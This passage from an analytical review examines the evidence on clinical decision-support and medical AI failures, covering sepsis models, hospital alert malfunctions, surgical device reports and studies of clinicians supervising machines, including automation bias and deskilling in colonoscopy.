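The overall agreement of 73.3% is misleading because, for propofol, the system and the anaesthetist were counted as agreeing whenever both changed the dose, even if one raised it and the other lowered it. This happened in 1,717 of the 5,463 matched changes. Counting these as disagreements lowers overall agreement to about 53%.

The five-minute window was also long enough that a system recommending changes at random moments would often have matched. Anaesthetists changed the propofol about six times per patient, and the median operation lasted 74 minutes, so six windows cover about 40% of that time.

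For the other drugs together, agreement was 26.3%. The system recommended most of the doses that the anaesthetists gave, but it also recommended 1,570 that they didn't give. Its fixed limits are probably the main reason for these extra recommendations. For example, it recommends urapidil when the systolic pressure exceeds 130 and the diastolic pressure is at least 60, but many anaesthetists would not treat a systolic pressure of 135. The written limits also have a gap. A patient with a pressure of 190/55 meets none of the conditions for urapidil, because when the diastolic pressure is under 60 the mean must be above 110, and this patient's mean is about 100.

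Chen and colleagues suggest that the system may be more proactive than the anaesthetists and follow the guidelines more closely. That could be true in some cases, but nobody independently judged whether the system or the anaesthetists were right. They acknowledge that blindly following a recommendation in the wrong direction could leave a patient dangerously oversedated or awake during surgery. One of the researchers is the legal representative of the company that holds the patent.

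The study provides very little evidence about emergencies because it included only planned, non-cardiac operations on patients who were healthy or whose disease, even if severe, was not life-threatening. More than 90% of the operations were minimally invasive. The study also excluded patients with incomplete monitor or pump data, which simplified the analysis but may have removed many of the cases in which a sensor came loose or a device failed.

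### Rare events inside a large trial

TECTONICS had much broader entry criteria and included emergency surgery, but outcomes in a rare emergency barely affect an average over 35,000 patients. At the British rate of 4.3 per 10,000, each group would contain about 15 cases of anaphylaxis. If one in ten of these patients died, halving the death rate would save less than one life in a group with more than 600 deaths from all causes. That effect would be hard to detect, and so would the effect of a system that doubled the death rate from anaphylaxis.

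Small trials may contain no rare emergencies. With 60 patients, HYPE had about a 1 in 40 chance of including at least one case of anaphylaxis. Its result therefore reflects the common causes of low blood pressure, such as too much anaesthetic or too little fluid. These often develop over several minutes and change the pressure wave before the pressure falls, whereas a torn artery or a sudden gas embolism may cause no change until it falls.

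The average can also hide harm from the response to a correct warning. For example, the index may rise because a patient is bleeding where the surgeon can't see it. A drug that narrows the blood vessels will restore the pressure for a while, so a trial will record less hypotension even though the patient is still bleeding. A treatment protocol that checks how full the heart is should reduce this risk, but 60 or even 200 patients are too few to show how often it works.

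Patients in trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index usually had an arterial catheter, which anaesthetists tend to use when they expect complications. A healthy patient having a short operation normally has only a blood pressure cuff that inflates every few minutes, so the index would have no arterial pressure waveform to analyse if that patient had a severe reaction to an antibiotic.

Ethical obligations also made it harder for TECTONICS to measure the effect of alerts in emergencies. Control tower staff could see alerts for patients in the usual-care group. They were not supposed to share them, but had to call the operating room if they noticed an immediate danger, such as a patient receiving no anaesthetic. They contacted the operating room team about an alert in 238 usual-care operations. If this saved a patient's life, the trial still counted that survival in the usual-care group's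 results.

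## Failures observed in hospitals and reported to regulators

During a trial, researchers check that the system is running, but in ordinary use a hospital may keep the same system for many years while drug codes, other software and patients change. Evidence about failures in ordinary use comes from hospitals' investigations of their own systems and from reports to regulators. The investigations explain causes much better, but they mostly concern reminders and warnings in clinics and on wards. The reports also cover surgical devices but rarely explain what went wrong.

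### An alert that faded away

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid gland underactive. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a rule in the record system suggested a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, so it still checked for 40.

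The fault lasted more than three years. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that one of them discovered it by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the system. The alert he had picked as an example did not appear for several test patients. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

The alert failed gradually. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their clinicians still got reminders. New patients had the new code, but they weren't due for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code came off the drug. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts were missing by the end, or 29% of the expected number.

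When a new patient's record had no code 40, the rule treated the patient as not taking amiodarone, which is the closed-world assumption in practice.

### Three more faults at the same hospital

The discovery led the team to plot the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and look for odd patterns. They investigated four faults in total:

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
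| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | A drug code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | Over 3 years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | A software upgrade had a side effect | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | A drug-classification service failed | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

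The two conditions in the lead rule concerned the child's sex and smoking status. Somebody had added them, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should match, so the computer always evaluated them as false and the alert never appeared. The hospital's change log contained no entry for this rule after 2006, and a software fault had spoiled the automatic log, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Somebody had already removed the conditions, again without recording it, and the alert had been working since 2011.

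Being able to read a rule helps little if the documentation is wrong. At this hospital, the documented rule differed from the rule in the computer for more than two years.

The extra alerts were much easier to notice. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for a mammogram and a cervical smear, and many users complained at once. Users also reported the antiplatelet fault almost immediately, but finding its cause took several weeks because the rule itself was correct. It relied on a separate service to identify drugs that stop platelets from clotting, such as aspirin. After a restart, the service listed no such drugs, so the rule suggested one for every patient with coronary artery disease, even those already taking one.

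These are counts of alerts, not patients, and the same alert can appear several times in one visit. Wright and colleagues did not measure harm. *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?*, a legal analysis from 2022, notes that serious lapses attributed to decision-support systems have harmed some patients.

Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, to find out whether other hospitals had similar faults. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen mentioned software upgrades as a cause, and 18 mentioned changes to codes or data fields. The sample was small, and those who had seen malfunctions may have been more willing to reply. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites. Users seldom report an alert that fails to appear, so hospitals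 that depend on user reports will mostly find faults that produce extra alerts.

Later work describes the same kinds of fault in other hospitals. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream. Some faults produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) says that similar malfunctions tend to recur across healthcare organisations after changes in guidelines, workflows or software.

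### How many alerts clinicians receive and follow

Even a system that works correctly can produce a very large number of alerts. Wright and colleagues estimate that without the upgrade fault, the Boston system would have generated about 381,000 reminders in those few days. Many would have been repeats, because the software regenerated a reminder whenever a new user opened the patient's record.

*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial from 2022 and 2023 in which alerts warned clinicians about unsuitable prescriptions of two blood thinners. Clinicians accepted the recommendation in 83 of 243 encounters (34.2%). In the rest, they overrode the alert, meaning they dismissed it without following its advice.

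How often clinicians appear to follow alerts depends on what researchers count as following them. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) covers alerts at Geneva University Hospitals about drugs that can delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. As the title indicates, clinicians usually monitored the patient instead of changing the treatment. Counting only changed prescriptions would class most of these alerts as failures, although an extra ECG may have been the right response.

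Staff changed treatment after far fewer of the intensive-care alarms described earlier, while anaesthetists in TECTONICS followed more of the control tower's advice. These rates aren't directly comparable, and none of them is a general override rate for hospitals. Still, it makes sense that staff would act more often on advice a colleague had already filtered.

Overriding an alert can also be correct. During the antiplatelet fault, clinicians had good reason to dismiss most of the alerts. A sudden rise in overrides can therefore help a hospital find a rule that produces false alerts. It can't help find a fault like the amiodarone one, which kept alerts from appearing and so left clinicians with nothing to override.

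### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 by adding up weighted information from the patient's record.

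The model performed poorly in an independent validation in 2021. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures.

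One reason may be that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent predictive ability came from the doctors' own suspicions. Dutta and colleagues cite another study in which the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. A bleeding detector that recognises the surgeon's clamp similarly depends on the surgeon having already noticed the bleeding.

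Results varied considerably between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first model. Some of this variation arose because researchers defined sepsis differently and not all of them excluded predictions made after treatment.

COVID-19 then changed the mix of patients, but the model's weights were fixed. Severe COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and organ failure, as bacterial sepsis does, and hospitals that postponed planned surgery had sicker patients on average. Both changes would likely have raised the share of patients with alerts, even if the software had no fault. Not all the extra alerts were false, because severe COVID-19 can itself meet the criteria for sepsis. But alerts designed to prompt treatment for a bacterial infection would be less useful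 for patients with a virus.

### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before, and it can be trained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

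| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. Version 1's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 remained fairly accurate when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to check for sepsis).

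The last row of the table matters because the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a count was available. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The thresholds also show why one hospital can't simply copy another's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, but the threshold that caught the same share at Emory was 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold.

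False alerts are still common. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at another health system, Mass General Brigham. They did not show the scores to clinicians, so the scores could not influence treatment, which is part of the definition of sepsis. The test covered 198,494 visits in less than six months. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, but 21.2% of visits reached the threshold and only 11.4% of those involved sepsis.

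The researchers applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits. One identified 5,832 cases and another 2,366. For patients admitted after surgery, the model's area under the curve was 0.84 with the first definition and 0.60 with the third. A hospital could therefore conclude that the model worked well for its surgical patients or that it was little better than chance, depending on the definition it chose.

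Neither study measured whether the new model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues mention a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. They warn that the hospital may have started to detect milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment had not improved.

Many hospitals have not switched to the better model, version 2. According to Epic's figures, quoted by Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

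### The TruDi navigation system

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain, the eyes and major arteries. A navigation system shows them where their instruments are on a scan of the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System in 2021, about three years after the device went on the market.

Before the change, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to a Reuters investigation republished in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Since then, it has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.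 One patient's nose leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the artificial intelligence contributed to their injuries. One of them also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the device but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that the device was in use during operations in which something went wrong. Integra says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its artificial intelligence caused any injury. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, and a court order restricts access to some of the evidence.

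The average number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, from eight reports in three years to at least 100 in about four. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can calculate whether the risk also rose. If surgeons used the device nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Reports may also become more common once lawsuits draw attention to a device, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

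Even a higher risk per operation would not show that machine learning was responsible. According to Acclarent, the machine-learning software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports concern the displayed position of the instruments, which the navigation system already tracked before Acclarent added machine learning. A wrong position could come from the tracking hardware, from poor alignment between the scan and the patient's head, or from new software that interfered with the old. If the device stores its raw tracking data, engineers could run the data from an injured patient's operation through both software versions and see whether the displayed positions differ.

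The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are also not independent evidence. He was a paid consultant to Acclarent. One suit alleges that he had warned the company about unresolved problems, but Reuters could not establish whether he did.

### Reports about other devices with artificial intelligence

The FDA's list of devices that use artificial intelligence contained 1,357 products at the time of a Reuters investigation, which found at least 1,401 reports about them from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may also involve software, because a clinician who sees a wrong result usually can't tell which component produced it.

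A later investigation can greatly change the explanation of a reported failure. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed or to user confusion. But the company did not fully explain each incident, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

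Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, because a company or regulator has decided that a product needs correction or removal. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (April 2025) found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether recalls were linked to a lack of clinical validation. According to Tuoi Tre News, the study found 182 recalls of 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation.

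*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (June 2026) found that missing information on clinical performance studies was one of the factors most strongly associated with recall. Companies had formally withdrawn few of the devices from the market. Studies in patients may expose faults before a product is sold, which could explain the association, but companies that skip such studies may also differ in other ways. A device that has not been recalled is not necessarily safe, because a manufacturer that monitors its product closely will find more faults and may recall it more often than one that doesn't.

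### Adverse events in robotic surgery

The largest count of reported problems with surgical robots is older and covers robots that surgeons controlled almost entirely by hand. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used language-processing software to analyse reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a July 2026 review, they found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, over a period in which surgeons performed an estimated 1.75 million robotic operations.

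Injuries and deaths together came to about 88 per 100,000 robotic operations, based on an estimate of the total number of operations. The annual rate was fairly stable from 2007. The rate of adverse events was about twice as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. That may be because surgeons in the higher-rate specialties had less experience with robots, but their operations are also often more dangerous.

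The most common specific problems were mechanical or electrical. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of reports, electricity arced from an instrument in 10.5%, and an instrument moved or switched on unintentionally in 8.6%. System and software errors made up 5.0%. In 7.3% of the events, the surgeon had to abandon the robot and continue by another method, so surgeons needed to be able to take over even when the robot made no decisions of its own.

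*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports about robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. The reports described 546 events, 304 of which were hardware failures during the operation.

These figures reveal little about machine situation awareness. A robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements makes no judgements that could be wrong, so a low share of software errors in such robots is no reason to expect a low share in robots that recognise tissue and choose their own actions.

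### Why the counts are hard to interpret

According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report to MAUDE when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious harm, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Clinicians and patients can also report voluntarily.

A report therefore depends on somebody suspecting the device. If a navigation display is two millimetres off and the surgeon injures an artery, the team may attribute the injury to difficult anatomy. Even when users suspect the software, the information may not reach anyone else. At the Boston hospital, users often knew about the malfunctions, but the developers and the people responsible for safety were mostly unaware of them.

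Under-reporting makes failure counts too low, while duplicate reports and incidents in which the device was present but played no part make them too high. These errors probably differ in size between devices, so even comparing two robots by their number of reports is unreliable. Reports are most useful for showing that a particular kind of failure may exist. Measuring how often it happens requires a record of every operation, including the uneventful ones.

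### Which failures are easier to see?

How quickly people notice a failure depends partly on whether it adds or removes alerts. Users in Boston were annoyed by extra alerts and complained within days, but missing alerts lasted for years because they bothered nobody. This applies to both rules and learned models, although the two differ in how easily someone can find and confirm the cause.

Once Wright and colleagues suspected the amiodarone rule, the error was obvious from comparing the code in the rule with the code in the records. The first sepsis model gave every patient a score, as designed, and no single line of it was wrong. Its poor performance became apparent only when researchers compared the scores with the outcomes of thousands of patients, in a validation study that appeared three years after the model's release. Hospitals could have made this comparison earlier with their own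 records, but Wong and colleagues note that many introduce such tools without doing so.

Learned models are also vulnerable to the faults that affect rules, and the faults may be harder to notice in a model. Before Mass General Brigham could use version 2, staff had to match the model's inputs to the hospital's own data fields. The model accepts missing values, so if someone changed a drug code later, it would probably keep running without that input and produce somewhat different scores. The amiodarone rule, by contrast, stopped working entirely for each patient with the new code.

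Counting alerts exposed the lead fault, and the method works for both kinds of system. The counts are harder to interpret for a learned model because they can change without a fault. If lead alerts for two-year-olds drop to zero in a hospital that still treats them, something is broken, but a doubling of sepsis alerts could be due to a software fault, a winter of influenza or a new virus.

Running fictional test patients through the system is another easy check. A test patient with the new amiodarone code and a start date more than a year earlier would have exposed the broken rule immediately. For a learned model, a change in the score of an unchanged test patient would reveal a lost input or an unannounced update. Test patients would not reveal distribution shift, because they stay the same while the real patients change.

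Detecting that shift requires comparing predictions with outcomes. This is feasible for sepsis, because a large hospital treats thousands of cases, but hardly feasible for gas embolism. At the rate given earlier for keyhole gynaecological surgery, a hospital that performs 1,000 such operations a year would see about one case every seven or eight years. If a change of equipment made a learned embolism detector less accurate, the hospital could keep using it for most of a decade before a patient's emergency revealed the fault.

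## Studies of clinicians supervising machines

If an embolism detector fails to sound an alarm, the anaesthetist in the room may still notice that something is wrong. Nearly all the systems described so far rely on this kind of oversight, in which a person monitors the machine and can correct it, stop it or take over. Researchers have tested parts of people's ability to do this, mostly in radiology and colonoscopy, where they can count missed findings.

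### Four forms of oversight

The demands on the supervisor depend on the form of oversight:

| Form | Must notice | Must understand | Must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A proposal that doesn't suit the patient | What would be better | Reject or change it | Seconds to minutes, while the machine waits |
| Monitoring with power to stop | The first sign of trouble, without a prompt | Whether it is dangerous | Stop the machine | From the first sign until the harm, often seconds |
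| Taking over on request | The request | The state of the patient and the machine | Continue the task by hand | From the request until the patient suffers harm |
| Reviewing afterwards | A pattern or event in the records | Its cause | Correct the system | Days to months |

An anaesthetist who accepts or rejects a recommended propofol dose approves each action, while a surgeon who watches a robot mill bone monitors it and may have very little time to intervene. If the tool is 3 mm from an artery and moving towards it at 2 mm per second, the surgeon has 1.5 seconds to see the problem, decide and press the stop button.

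Some machines also can't be stopped safely. A cutting tool can usually stay still for a minute, but a ventilator can't, so its supervisor must be ready to take over as well as to stop it. Reviewing a case afterwards may protect later patients, but it can't help the patient whose care went wrong.

### Approving wrong suggestions

When a person has to approve a machine's answer, they see it before giving their own. This is a difficulty with approval, though it looks like the safest of the four because nothing happens until the person agrees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how artificial intelligence affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much seeing the machine's answer first matters.

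Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
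|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't measure how the same people would have rated the 12 images with no suggestion. Some of the errors would have happened anyway, but a drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers is far too large to blame on difficult images alone.

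The suggestions did not come from a real product, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice. Real errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

Clinicians also accept some software errors in other tasks. *Black Box Warning*, a review about language models in infectious disease, cites a study of ECGs that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The clinicians caught most of the errors, a much larger share than in the mammogram experiment. This may be because a doctor can check an ECG for an irregular rhythm in a few seconds, whereas choosing a BI-RADS category requires judgement.

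*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, supports this explanation. It reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. It also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice made the professionals much less accurate than they were without advice. Correct advice raised the probability of a right decision "by a factor of ten". This probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold.

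### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent, confident prose, which might make wrong answers more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly. Trials of language-model advice have mostly tested whether it helps, and have often found that it doesn't help much.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 randomised trial of 50 physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 in training. Half could use a language model along with their usual resources, and the rest had only those resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

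The physicians had access to a better answer but made little use of it, perhaps because they didn't trust it or didn't know how to ask for it. This is the opposite of automation bias, so supervisors can fail both by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting or ignoring good advice. The physicians also spent about nine minutes on each case, and an anaesthetist whose patient is losing oxygen doesn't have that long.

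*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians copied the chatbot's output in a trial with real patients. A classifier did hardly better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's output. I think the evidence is weaker, because if the chatbot usually suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if the physicians accepted every suggestion, including the few wrong ones.

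Neither trial planted errors, so neither measured how often a physician would catch one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* studied conditions closer to those of an operating room, because its system made suggestions by voice while the physician was still gathering information. The paper reports a sign of overreliance. A suggestion made this early may influence which questions the physician asks next, and therefore what evidence against the suggestion the physician finds.

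### Looking at something without seeing it

A person who monitors a machine must notice trouble without a prompt or a proposal to examine. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known test of this ability in medicine, by Drew and colleagues at the Harvard Visual Attention Lab. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

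Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it. This is inattentional blindness, in which someone misses an obvious but unexpected object because their attention is on another task. Because the study included only 24 radiologists, the true share who would miss it could be from about 63% to 95%.

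One objection is that a gorilla is irrelevant to a radiologist's job. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to find abnormalities other than the one they are looking for, and may have specific search strategies for them, but that training would not include gorillas. However, the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology, and some of them used clinically important unexpected objects, such as a large breast mass.

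The objection makes the result more worrying for unexpected events. Search strategies, like written rules, help with abnormalities that somebody has anticipated. A surgeon who is checking whether a robot's tool stays on the planned line is doing a search task much like counting nodules, and blood pooling at the edge of the picture could go unnoticed, as the gorilla did. Surgeons are also interrupted as they work. *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020) found frequent errors and many distractions during planned keyhole operations.

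The machine's markings may narrow attention further. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when software was marking polyps. The endoscopists may have searched more efficiently or less carefully, and the distance alone can't show which.

### How teams behave during adverse events

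*Using the Operating Room Black Box to Assess Surgical Team Member Adaptation* (Incze, Pinkney and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against a common assumption in arguments for human oversight, that people are at their best when something unexpected happens. The researchers recorded 23 keyhole operations at a large community teaching hospital using the OR Black Box, which captures video, sound and other data. Surgeons identified the adverse events, and human-factors researchers coded 1,015 instances of teamwork skills by role.

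Some skills became much more frequent during adverse events. Nurses showed backup behaviour, such as asking for help when someone needed it, 13.9 times an hour, compared with 2.2 times otherwise. Surgeons and trainees spoke more openly about errors and concerns. But nurses, anaesthetists, surgeons and trainees all showed situation-assessment skills less often.

The measure is limited because the coders could record only what people said and did. According to *AI in Surgical Safety* (2025), from Surgical Safety Technologies, which sells the recorder, situation assessment meant telling the team about the status of a task, explaining the plan or bringing people together to solve a problem. The measure could therefore miss the awareness of a surgeon who understands the situation but stops talking to clamp an artery.

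Still, silence can be harmful when each member of the team sees different signs. If the anaesthetist does not mention the falling pressure, the surgeon has only the camera picture to go on. The study covers 23 operations at one hospital, and none involved supervising a machine. It nevertheless suggests that human performance also declines during unexpected events, so a fair comparison would test people and machines under the same conditions.

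### Taking over

A clinician who takes over from a machine must first understand the situation. An anaesthetist taking over from a closed-loop propofol system, for example, has to find out how much of the drug the patient has received, whether the brain-monitor reading is credible and what the surgeon is about to do. An anaesthetist who had been adjusting the pump by hand would already know most of this.

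The systems described earlier provide only indirect evidence about clinicians taking over from machines. In the rabbit experiments, the handover that failed was from surgeon to robot. Surgeons have had to abandon robots during operations, but they had been moving the instruments by hand until then, so they knew what they had just cut. A surgeon who had only been watching would take over with less information.

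A machine can gain time by stopping in a safe position before it signals for help. This works well if the tissue is intact. But a patient who is bleeding at 500 ml a minute will lose a litre during two minutes spent working out what has happened.

A good takeover experiment would run the automation in a simulator for a realistic length of time and then make it fail, with a warning in some sessions and without one in others. Researchers could compare the supervising clinicians' time to the first correct action with that of clinicians who had been in control all along. The difference would be the delay caused by supervising. Recording only whether clinicians eventually took over would miss most of this delay.

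### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Taking over also requires the skill to do the task, which people may lose without practice. The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, and the same endoscopists then worked with it on some days and without it on others.

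The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

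If the software caused the drop, this is a serious loss in a very short time. But several other things changed too:

- Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients from the waiting list. The centres did 1,382 of the colonoscopies in the study after the introduction, compared with 795 before, so the endoscopists may have been in more of a hurry.
- The study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out.
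- The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. The analysis adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over.
- The two centres with the highest detection rates before the change had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

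Zhou adds that it isn't clear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without the software were chosen at random. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also advises caution about concluding that artificial intelligence alone caused the drop.

The colonoscopies done with the software on give another reason for doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the rate before the software's introduction. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, such software raised detection by 8.1 points. Either the endoscopists had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation would also explain part of the drop in the unaided colonoscopies.

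Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because the control groups included endoscopists whose unaided skill had already declined. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used the software.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

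| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

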